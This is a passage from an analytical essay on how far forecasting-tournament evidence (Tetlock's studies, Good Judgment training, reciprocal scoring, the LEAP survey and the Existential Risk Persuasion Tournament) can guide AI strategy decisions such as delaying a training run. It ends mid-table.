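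Forecasters in the study followed the formula only loosely. Their answers for 10 and 25 years differed by an average of 8 percentage points from what their own five-year answers implied. Most people who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula, and their forecasts of nuclear war also fit it well:

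| Average forecast of nuclear war | 10 years | 25 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 5% | 11% | 40% |
| What their 10-year figure implies | | 12% | 40% |
| Non-specialists | 13% | 18% | 42% |
| What their 10-year figure implies | | 29% | 75% |

The comparison is rough because it uses group averages, but it shows that two groups can nearly agree about the risk over a century while one rates the risk over the next ten years more than twice as high as the other does. Someone deciding whether to delay a training run needs to know when the danger comes as well as how large it is in total, and an estimate of catastrophe "this century" leaves out much of this.

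A forecaster who departs from the formula isn't necessarily wrong, because the formula applies only if the annual risk is constant and the forecaster knows what it is. Someone might expect AI to be most dangerous during a few years of rapid change and safer afterwards. A forecaster might also be unsure of the rate. If the annual chance is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it averages 1%, but the chance over a century is the average of 0% and 86.7%, or about 43%, well below the 63.4% that the formula gives for a known rate of 1%.

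Waiting a few years does little to show whether an event's annual probability is 2% or zero. If it is 2%, there is still a 90% chance that the event won't happen in five years. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the 2% rate only from 50% to 47% after five years without the event.

### Forecasting the effects of an action

A strategy decision depends on forecasting the long-run effect of an action, rather than an event such as a nuclear test or border change. Interest in such forecasts comes partly from longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) contains a chapter by David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt on the prospects for forecasting the far future. According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay responding to the collection,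 Bernard and Vivalt think near-term forecasting can be informative but is fragile when the subject changes. The essay also mentions Vivalt's earlier finding that the effects of anti-poverty programs vary so much between settings that results from one are a limited guide to another.

Bernard found a way to test long-range forecasts without a long wait. Some randomized trials, in which researchers assign people to a program by chance, have measured the program's effects after about two years and again much later. Forecasters saw only the early results and predicted the later ones, according to Manifund's *Superforecaster predictions of long term impacts*. If the later results come from year ten, the task is much like an eight-year forecast, but researchers can score it as soon as those results are available. The research collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials that had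 measured effects for at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than lay people.

That is better evidence for the third premise than anything in the geopolitical studies, because it concerns what an action causes. A randomized trial includes a comparison group, so researchers can observe the difference the program made. Nobody can run such a trial of Anthropic's delay. The forecasters also had two years of results from the program itself, whereas an adviser on a training delay starts with none.

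Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* uses statistical forecasts of trial results to study how much weight a distant effect deserves. In its model, estimates of more distant effects are noisier, and a noisier estimate should move a person less from their starting assumption. Suppose a funder assumes that a program's effects are centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimated short-run effect of 2, with noise that also has a standard deviation of 1, should shrink to 1. An estimated long-run effect of 10, with noise that has a standard deviation of about 4.4, should shrink to 0.5, half the adjusted short-run effect. In the trial data, noise grew only gradually with time, which supports taking distant effects seriously, at least for programs like those in the trials.

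*When Decay Meets Stakes* makes a similar comparison with a simpler formula, in which skill at horizon *h* is e^(−*kh*). If *k* is 0.05, skill halves about every 14 years. At that rate, if the stakes grow in proportion to the horizon, skill times stakes peaks at 20 years. If the stakes instead grow by 3% a year and skill decays by 2%, the product keeps growing. These rates are invented for illustration. The essay proposes estimating *k* for AI by comparing old forecasts of AI benchmark results with the actual results, but a rate measured on benchmarks might not hold for forecasts of a policy's effects.

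### Whether AI moves slowly enough

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables, meaning subjects where most things would be the same 25 years later. AI capabilities don't meet that standard, because few people expect them to change so little. Some questions around AI strategy come closer, such as which countries will belong to an alliance or sign a treaty. But these are political questions, and they probably resemble border changes, where specialist knowledge didn't help, more than building a nuclear bomb.

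A variable can also change quickly and still be predictable if it follows a steady pattern. In *An empirical evaluation of some long-horizon macroeconomic forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested simple statistical models on ten economic variables, with data from up to 18 countries for each. Some of the models gave reasonably well-calibrated ranges for 10 and 25 years ahead, but calibration failed at 50 years.

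A forecast can be well calibrated at 25 years and still be too wide to guide a decision. For variables that don't return to a stable average, the model that worked was a random walk, which adds unpredictable steps to the current value, so its range widens every year. A laboratory could have an equally well-calibrated forecast of the state of AI in 2050 whose range included some outcomes in which delaying was wise and others in which it was a mistake.

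A decision maker who can revisit a decision sometimes doesn't need a long-range forecast. Anthropic can reconsider in January whether to extend its delay, so part of what it needs is a forecast of what six weeks of safety work will achieve. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can't undo publication, so it has to consider everything people might do with the model for as long as it remains useful.

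A fast transition to much more capable AI would also shorten the horizon of some strategic questions. If AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is three years away, forecasting whether a new law will be in force by then means looking only three years ahead, within the range where Tetlock's experts still had some skill. But the difficulty of a forecast depends on more than the number of years. Error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation, and if a transition brought decades of change in three years, a three-year forecast about AI could be as difficult as a 25-year forecast about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the best forecasters might be especially vulnerable to a sudden surge of events, because their judgments came closest to assuming a constant rate of risk.

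## When experience teaches good judgment and when it misleads

A forecaster's habits, such as assuming a steady rate of risk, come partly from experience. The fourth premise of the inference from tournaments is that someone can tell whose judgment deserves weight, and that usually depends on experience too. People trust a veteran surgeon or a superforecaster because each has made many similar judgments and seen the results. But people sometimes draw the wrong lesson from results or never see them.

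### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for recognizing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before giving his opinion. His predictions kept coming true because his hands carried typhoid from one patient to the next.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce a distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and connects each outcome to the judgment behind it. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing, late or misleading, so people can grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

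*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) refined the idea by separating the setting where a person learns something from the setting where they use it. In the paper's example, a manager sees how earlier job applicants' test scores compared with their work, then picks new applicants by test score.

| How the two settings compare | The manager's situation |
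|---|---|
| They match, apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly |
| The learning setting lacks some cases | The company never hired low scorers, so the manager doesn't know how they would have done |
| The learning setting includes cases that no longer arise | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed |
| Something distorted the results in the learning setting | The company gave the people it hired excellent mentors, so the test looks better than it is |
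| They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance |

An environment is kind only when the two settings match, with or without random error. The physician's case resembles the mentors' case because his own action produced the results he learned from. Seeing more cases reduces random error but may not fix the other problems, much as averaging forecasts removes noise but not bias. Hogarth and colleagues add that people tend to assume the two settings match, and that even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for their absence.

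For transfer, the tournament is the learning setting, and the AI strategy decision is where people use what they learned.

### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to find where they disagreed about trusting experts' intuition. Klein had spent much of his career studying people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgment, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

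Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to agree on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions and can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Good poker players also meet them, although they lose many hands. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because share prices already reflect any reliable public clue.

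Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding don't meet the second condition. The physics of fire is the same, but they have had no chance to practice on such a building. An AI laboratory deciding whether to delay a model more capable than any before it may be in a similar position.

Experts often can't tell whether they meet the conditions, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a sound one. Kahneman was especially concerned about professionals, including intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and very little on long-term ones. Their short-term success can make them overconfident about the long term. A funder who hires superforecasters to advise on AI strategy risks getting overconfident advice for the same reason.

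Kahneman and Klein classed long-term political forecasting with stock picking, as a task where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. This is somewhat overstated, because the experts in Tetlock's study still predicted about 13% of the variation in outcomes in their longer-range forecasts. The two conditions also concern intuition, and a forecaster who writes down a base rate and adjusts it is partly calculating. But choosing the base rate and deciding how far to adjust it still require intuition.

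When cues are weak, a statistical formula often does better than an expert because it applies them consistently. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, formulas beat professionals in 63 and lost in eight. But building a formula requires many similar cases with measurable outcomes, and AI strategy decisions don't provide them.

### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project gave its forecasters much better conditions for learning, because they saw their scores on questions that resolved within months.

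Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested whether a course lasting less than an hour would make people more accurate. They assigned forecasters at random to take the course or go without. Besides base rates, averaging and common biases, it taught people to use statistical models and to revise forecasts in proportion to new evidence. From the third season it also covered politics, such as how institutions constrain leaders. These are the average scores of people working alone, on the project's doubled Brier scale:

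| Season | Untrained | Trained | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Fourth | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

That is a good gain for an hour's training, but it is less clear which part of the course produced it. In the first season, another group took a different course that taught them to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and they did 11% better than the untrained group. Trained forecasters also revised their answers more often, making 1.58 forecasts per question in the first season against 1.35 for untrained people. Some of the gain may have come from this extra effort.

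In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick boxes for the course principles they had used. Forecasts that cited comparable cases scored 0.17 on average (lower is better), while those that cited no principle scored 0.37. Forecasts that cited other people's perspectives scored 0.63, which is a problem for anyone who uses the tournament to support weighing many perspectives. But these comparisons weren't randomized, and people may have found comparable cases mainly for easy questions and looked for other perspectives mainly on hard ones.

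Forecasters without training learned surprisingly little from a season of practice. In the second season, untrained returning forecasters scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third, they scored 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33 (lower is better). The returning group looked slightly worse because it had lost its superforecasters. A season of scored questions still seems to have helped most people less than an hour of instruction.

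### Three tasks in AI strategy

AI strategy involves several kinds of judgment, and people get much better feedback on some than on others. Forecasting benchmark scores comes closest to a kind learning environment. Developers publish results on standard tests when they release new models, so a forecaster can get several clear answers a year, and an outsider's forecast doesn't affect the score.

The feedback is representative as long as progress follows a pattern the forecaster has had a chance to learn. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can still be kind if people can infer how it changes, as they do with the seasons. A sudden acceleration would make past feedback unrepresentative. Benchmark scores are also a weak guide to what happens when millions of people use a model, so a good record of forecasting them mostly justifies trusting the forecaster's next benchmark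 forecast.

Feedback on how a laboratory responds to a rule is slower, and may take a year or more after the rule comes into force. A forecaster may see only a handful of cases, and these aren't a fair sample, because nobody observes the response to a rule that a government considered but never adopted. Like the manager who never saw low scorers at work, an adviser who has watched laboratories accept mild rules may have little idea how they would react to a strict one.

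The people involved can also hide the outcome, or change it because of a forecast. If Congress barred Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, a contractor could rename one, keep using it and appear to comply. Someone who had predicted compliance would then get a good score for a wrong forecast. Officials who expected evasion might also add inspections that prevented it, which would make their forecast look mistaken.

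Judging whether an intervention lowered the risk of catastrophe is the most wicked of these tasks. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a delay cut the risk from 2% to 1% or that it did nothing. The chance of avoiding catastrophe was 99% if the delay worked and 98% if it didn't. So if no catastrophe follows, the funder's confidence that the delay worked should rise only from 50% to 50.3%.

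A successful warning can also remove the evidence that it was right. Suppose an adviser tells a laboratory that a new model has a 30% chance of helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. The laboratory spends six weeks fixing the model, and no attack occurs. Unlike the typhoid physician, who made bad predictions come true, this adviser may have made a good warning look like a false alarm. The adviser's Brier score is 0.09, which is worse than the 0.0004 of a colleague who said 2%. Asking both for the chance of an attack without the fix wouldn't help, because nobody could score those answers once the laboratory had made the fix.

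Past experience with AI models is unrepresentative too. AI has not caused a global catastrophe, so people who have judged releases have no experience of the cases that matter most. Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after one bad result and never find out whether it was bad luck. A laboratory that loses customers while delaying a release might refuse to delay another, even if the second delay would have gone well.

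Laboratories can make parts of this task easier to learn from. They can test whether six weeks of work made a model less willing to help with attacks, and get the answer almost immediately. Simulations can also help. When Hogarth and Soyer let people watch repeated outcomes of a simulated random process, the participants gave quite accurate answers to problems that people usually get wrong. But the experimenters knew the rules of those processes, whereas people who design a rehearsal for an AI crisis have to assume how the crisis would unfold. If those assumptions are wrong, participants may learn the wrong lessons.

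### Whether good habits carry over

People who think forecasting skill transfers can reply that kind environments teach general habits that help even where feedback is poor, such as looking for base rates and revising a forecast when the evidence changes. Open Philanthropy has acted on a similar view. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* calls the one-hour training experiment "especially compelling" and describes the funder's plan to train its staff with a calibration game.

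There is good evidence that forecasting skill carries over between topics within a tournament. Mellers et al. found that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, on more subjects than any one person could specialize in. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* links accuracy to general qualities such as open-mindedness and skill at detecting patterns. But the best forecasters in that study also knew more about geopolitics, which might not help with AI.

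*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested superforecasters on reasoning problems that were less like tournament questions. In one, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Participants had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is 7.8%. Of the superforecasters, 40% came within a percentage point, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Across five such problems, superforecasters were right 34% to 78% of the time and ordinary forecasters 13% to 49%.

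These results show that the same people tend to be good at both tasks, but they don't show that the tournament taught them a general skill. The project had selected superforecasters for their accuracy and put them in teams, while the ordinary forecasters in the comparison had worked alone without training. When superforecasters got a problem wrong, they were usually about as far off as others who got it wrong. Each problem also supplied all the numbers needed, whereas someone advising on a training delay has to decide which numbers are relevant and often has to guess them.

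Chang and colleagues suggest that a habit of checking base rates could have helped American intelligence agencies before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but a commission later found that it had none. By the researchers' count, about 13% of all countries had such weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, but the agencies' assessments never mentioned a base rate. The example benefits from hindsight, and a narrower reference class would have given a higher figure because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. But an analyst who checked the base rate would at least have had to explain why Iraq was so different from the average country.

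### Habits that fail during rapid change

Tournaments may also teach habits that stop working when change becomes more common. Many short-range questions ask about changes that are unlikely within a few months, so forecasters can score well by leaning toward no change. Suppose someone gives every proposed change a 10% chance. If 10% of the changes happen, their average Brier score is 0.09. If 40% happen, the same forecasts score 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

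Forecasters are sometimes right to keep their forecasts nearly unchanged after dramatic news. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, gives an example from March 2023. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures prices moved sharply toward an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. The company's superforecasters "barely budged" because the Fed had given no sign of a change, and the Fed raised rates again that month. A company that sells forecasts has a reason to choose examples that flatter its forecasters, but this one does show that holding steady worked under pressure.

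The record on faster-moving subjects is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports on forecasts from 2022. Superforecasters badly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

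These forecasters had trouble telling which fields were about to move quickly. The same group expected too little change in one field and too much in another, so a general bias toward no change doesn't explain their errors. Forecasters can correct this mistake on benchmarks after a few surprising results. But if it also affects their estimates of catastrophic risk, there may be no result to correct it before a laboratory has to decide.

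## How to score forecasts that resolve late or never

Suppose a laboratory asks two advisers how likely its next model is to cause human extinction. One says 1% and the other says one in a million. Both expect humanity to survive, so its survival would do little to show whose forecast was better, and nobody would be left to compare them after an extinction. To decide whom to trust, the laboratory can look at how the advisers did on other questions or score them on something it can observe now.

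### Whether a track record can expose exaggerated risks

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle a disagreement about how likely a rare danger is. An adviser who says 1% might exaggerate the probability of rare dangers by a factor of thousands and still have a better overall record than the other adviser, because of slightly better forecasts on everyday questions.

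They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

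The reasoning works for any small floor *e*. G's answers differ from the truth on only a fraction *e* of the questions. On those, F's expected advantage is roughly *e* under the log score and *e*² under the Brier score, so over all questions it averages roughly *e*² and *e*³. Luck gives each question's score a variance of about 0.1, so the averages over *N* questions differ by chance by about √(0.1/*N*). Detecting F's advantage therefore takes on the order of 1/*e*⁴ questions under the log score and 1/*e*⁶ under the Brier score. With the constants included, a 1% floor requires about two billion questions for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score.

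But most of that luck comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If F and G answer the same ones, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above the floor, and the luck on those questions cancels out. Where the true probability *p* is below the floor, F's expected Brier advantage is (*e* − *p*)², which averages *e*³/3 over all questions. The variance of the difference is about *e*⁴/3, nearly all of it from the few rare events that happen. For F to have a 95% chance of winning, the average advantage has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero, so

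*N* ≈ 1.645² × (*e*⁴/3) / (*e*³/3)² ≈ 8.1/*e*²

An organizer who asks only about events with true probabilities below the floor needs even fewer, about 8.1/*e*.

| Design, using the Brier score | Floor of 1% | Floor of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2 trillion | 2 × 10³⁶ |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 81,000 | 8 trillion |
| Same questions, rare events only | 810 | 8 million |

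The question counts in the last two rows are slightly too low because they were calculated as if the total difference followed a bell curve. In the 810-question test, only about four of the events would happen, and allowing for this raises the number of questions needed to nearly 1,000. The log score does no better than the Brier score in these designs.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call systematic overestimation of such risks "simply empirically undetectable". Their pessimism is better founded for tiny probabilities, because telling one in 100,000 apart from one in a million in the same way would take about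 300,000 events.

Someone still has to find questions about rare events, and the Good Judgment Project's records are little help because the tournament left out events that experts thought less than 10% likely. Real forecasters also disagree about ordinary events, and luck on those would affect their scores again, so an organizer would have to score rare events separately. An adviser who passed a test on 1,000 rare events, such as unusual accidents or extreme weather, might still exaggerate the danger from AI, which has no agreed reference class.

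Weather forecasters have some of the data that such a test needs. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that forecasts can be well calibrated by the usual definitions and still be unreliable for extremes. It introduces separate checks for extremes and applies them to a standard set of weather forecasts. But at the time there were no methods for correcting forecasts that fail such checks, largely because nobody had the tools to evaluate the corrected forecasts.

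Some rare events involving AI also allow repeated trials. A developer who has tested a model on far fewer than a million queries may want to know whether any of a million user queries will draw a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to extrapolate from the test. The researchers estimate each test query's probability *p* of drawing the harmful answer and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that one query in a million would exceed. With only ten points, the forecast depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The developer can check it by running more queries, but a forecast of human extinction can't be checked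 with repeated trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts of rare risks upward. Under the log score, a person who says 0% and turns out to be wrong gets an infinite penalty, so someone unsure of the risk should stay toward the high end of their range. If an adviser thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the forecast with the best expected score is the mean, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure. That mean follows from the adviser's own beliefs and is the right probability for calculating expected losses, so it doesn't exaggerate the risk. It misleads only if a reader takes it for a precise estimate.

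### Scoring people against each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a score that doesn't need an outcome. It works in four steps:

1. An organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Everyone answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
3. The organizer finds the median answer in each group.
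4. Each person earns a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their answer and the other group's median.

The idea is that a person who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by researching it carefully too. The researchers illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if all three give the same estimate of pandemic deaths. Someone who makes no effort would say zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modeling suggests 500 million. If all three say zero, they win, and none of them gains by changing their answer. The same is true if they all say 100 million or all say 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, they can win only by doing it too.

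This assumes that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. That is plausible for a question with good data, but less so for human extinction from AI, where careful people have reached very different answers.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge four ways reciprocal scoring can fail. People may shade their answers because they expect the other group to be biased, ignore evidence they think the other group lacks, be lazy, or collude with a friend in the other group. For evidence that few people have, the researchers recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help an adviser who had seen a laboratory's confidential test results. Nobody in the other group could find those results, so reciprocal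 scoring would reward the adviser for leaving out the most important evidence.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

The first test compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on ten questions that would resolve within the month. In early June 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people from an online sample to three groups and asked them to forecast Covid-19 cases, oil prices, temperatures and similar quantities for 30 June. One group could win $100 for accuracy against the outcomes, the second could win it for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and the third could win it in a random draw.

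The researchers measured error in two ways, using either each person's middle estimate or their whole range of estimates. These are the groups' median errors, in standard deviations from the third group's average (lower is better):

| Group | Middle estimate | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
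| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against outcomes on the middle estimate (*p* = 0.40) but somewhat worse on the whole range (*p* = 0.03), which matters for anyone worried about extreme outcomes. Forecasters scored either way did better than those who had no incentive to be accurate.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people, but the design made the task easier than it would be on a question that never resolves. Participants had to predict the answers of superforecasters who were themselves competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so the superforecasters had a reason to be accurate. Two groups forecasting a catastrophe decades away would each be trying to match the other's forecasts, with neither scored on the outcome.

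The second test was closer to a strategy decision. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, with and without each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The researchers told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately and all else stayed equal, and treated the difference between the two estimates as the policy's effect.

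The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts suggested that the best option, a mask mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, would save over 40,000 lives in 2020. The forecasters rated bans on large gatherings among the least effective measures, which fits a later study of 114 European areas. But they rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The researchers point out that the order in their forecasting question was stricter than most American ones.

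The same forecasters underestimated deaths. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but the United States had already recorded nearly 317,000 by 29 September. These misses show that two independent teams of excellent forecasters can agree closely and still be wrong. Both teams had access to the same published models and news, so we would expect some agreement whether or not they were right. The misses don't show that the policy ranking was wrong, because someone can misjudge the course of an epidemic and still know which measures slow it.

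In an anonymous survey after the exercise, seven of the 19 respondents said that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. The average difference was small, about 15%.

### Why agreement can pay better than accuracy

Karger and colleagues use a model to explain why people should still report their beliefs. In it, each forecaster gets one private, unbiased clue about the truth. Forecasters want to be close to the truth, and the prize makes them also want to be close to the average forecast. With no other information, a forecaster's own clue is their best guess of both, so they report it.

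The model leaves out anything that all the forecasters can see. Suppose a published estimate is exactly as reliable as each person's private clue. Someone who cares only about the truth should give each half the weight. But the others can see the published estimate too, so it is a better guide to their answers than a private clue is. If *r* is the share of a person's motivation that comes from matching others, then in equilibrium the private clue gets a weight of

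(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.5 the weight falls from one-half to one-third, and at *r* = 0.9 it falls to about 9%. If people care only about the prize, they all repeat the published number and collect the full reward.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection about AI. The organizers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring and then published the median forecasts. Future participants can start from those medians and adjust them slightly. The range of forecasts might then narrow in later tournaments without any new evidence, and readers could mistake this for growing knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth when there is little evidence to find.

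Organizers can reduce the problem by recruiting people who haven't seen earlier results, though few serious forecasters of AI risk would qualify. They can also use this kind of scoring for judgments other than the final probability. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes testing how well people predict each other's views on which questions are most informative, which explanations are insightful and which measures would reduce a risk most. It recommends these scores only as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

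### When a forecast of opinions passes for a forecast of events

Forecasts of other people's views are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

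*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. An answer of 23% therefore predicted a share of votes rather than the probability of the scenario, and it didn't show how confident the expert was in that prediction.

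The blogger titotal then worked through an example of how far an expert's answer can be from the expert's actual probability. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and thinks that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it if it isn't. Under the squared-error score the panel used, the expert's best answer is the expected share, which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Under a score based on the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Neither answer is the expert's actual probability, and a reader can't recover it without knowing what the expert assumed about the other panelists.

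After exchanges with titotal, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the data remain a problem because many respondents may have answered the simpler question they expected to see. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so.

The institute chose its wording so that it could score the answers, since people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid but can still count the panel's votes. A member of the institute also argued that the wording keeps one stubborn panelist from deciding the result. titotal accepted that the problem affected one question out of 18 and didn't undermine the whole report, and suggested first asking each person for their own probability, then asking questions about the panel that the institute could score. A laboratory that commissions forecasts about a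 training delay could do the same to get each adviser's own opinion and a separate check on how well that adviser understands the others.

### Asking for very small probabilities

Even an honest adviser may not know how to express a tiny probability as a number. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a survey in which several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people the probabilities of eight to ten unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The second time, the researchers also asked for odds instead of percentages, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the examples.

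When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list in a follow-up, several people gave the lowest number still on it. Karger says they may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to express that the risk is very low. In either case, a funder can't treat their answers as measurements, because the list partly determined them. At the time of the interview, nobody had tried the experiment on superforecasters or AI experts. The effect would probably be weaker for them, because they are more used to small probabilities and many already have a number in mind. But even a hundredth of the effect would change an estimate by a factor of thousands.

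Breaking a danger into separate paths can also distort estimates of its probability. Suppose an AI catastrophe could happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance. The total is 10%, but people who see the list of small numbers tend to judge the catastrophe less likely than people who don't. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the original experiments on this effect and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of it. If the same holds for a panel on AI risk, the panel's median would probably change little, but a few very low answers could sharply reduce its geometric mean.

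Researchers can test question formats on events with known rates. They can ask one random group for the chance that lightning will kill a person, ask another group the same thing in a different format, and compare both answers with the statistics. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris, and results from the first few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. A laboratory could easily use the better formats with its own advisers. If the adviser who said 1% had meant only "very unlikely", the new answer might be much closer to one in a million. If the adviser still said 1%, the disagreement about AI would be real, and better question formats couldn't resolve it.

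## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Months of argument might resolve a disagreement about AI catastrophe even if better question formats can't. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters and experts together to forecast extinction and other disasters. It paid them for both accuracy and useful arguments. The tournament is the most direct test so far of whether tournament methods work on the judgments behind AI strategy decisions.

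### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute swaps these two numbers, but it also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 it lists. The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers, and about 30 of them answered as AI experts.

The tournament had 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers. Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much a developer would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. "Extinction" meant a human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died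 within five years.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and could revise again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made its last revisions.

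Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, described the payments in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. The organizers set money aside for accuracy bonuses to be paid in 2024, once the first questions had resolved. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. For questions about dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which paid people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

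### What the two groups forecast

These are the median forecasts of disasters caused by AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
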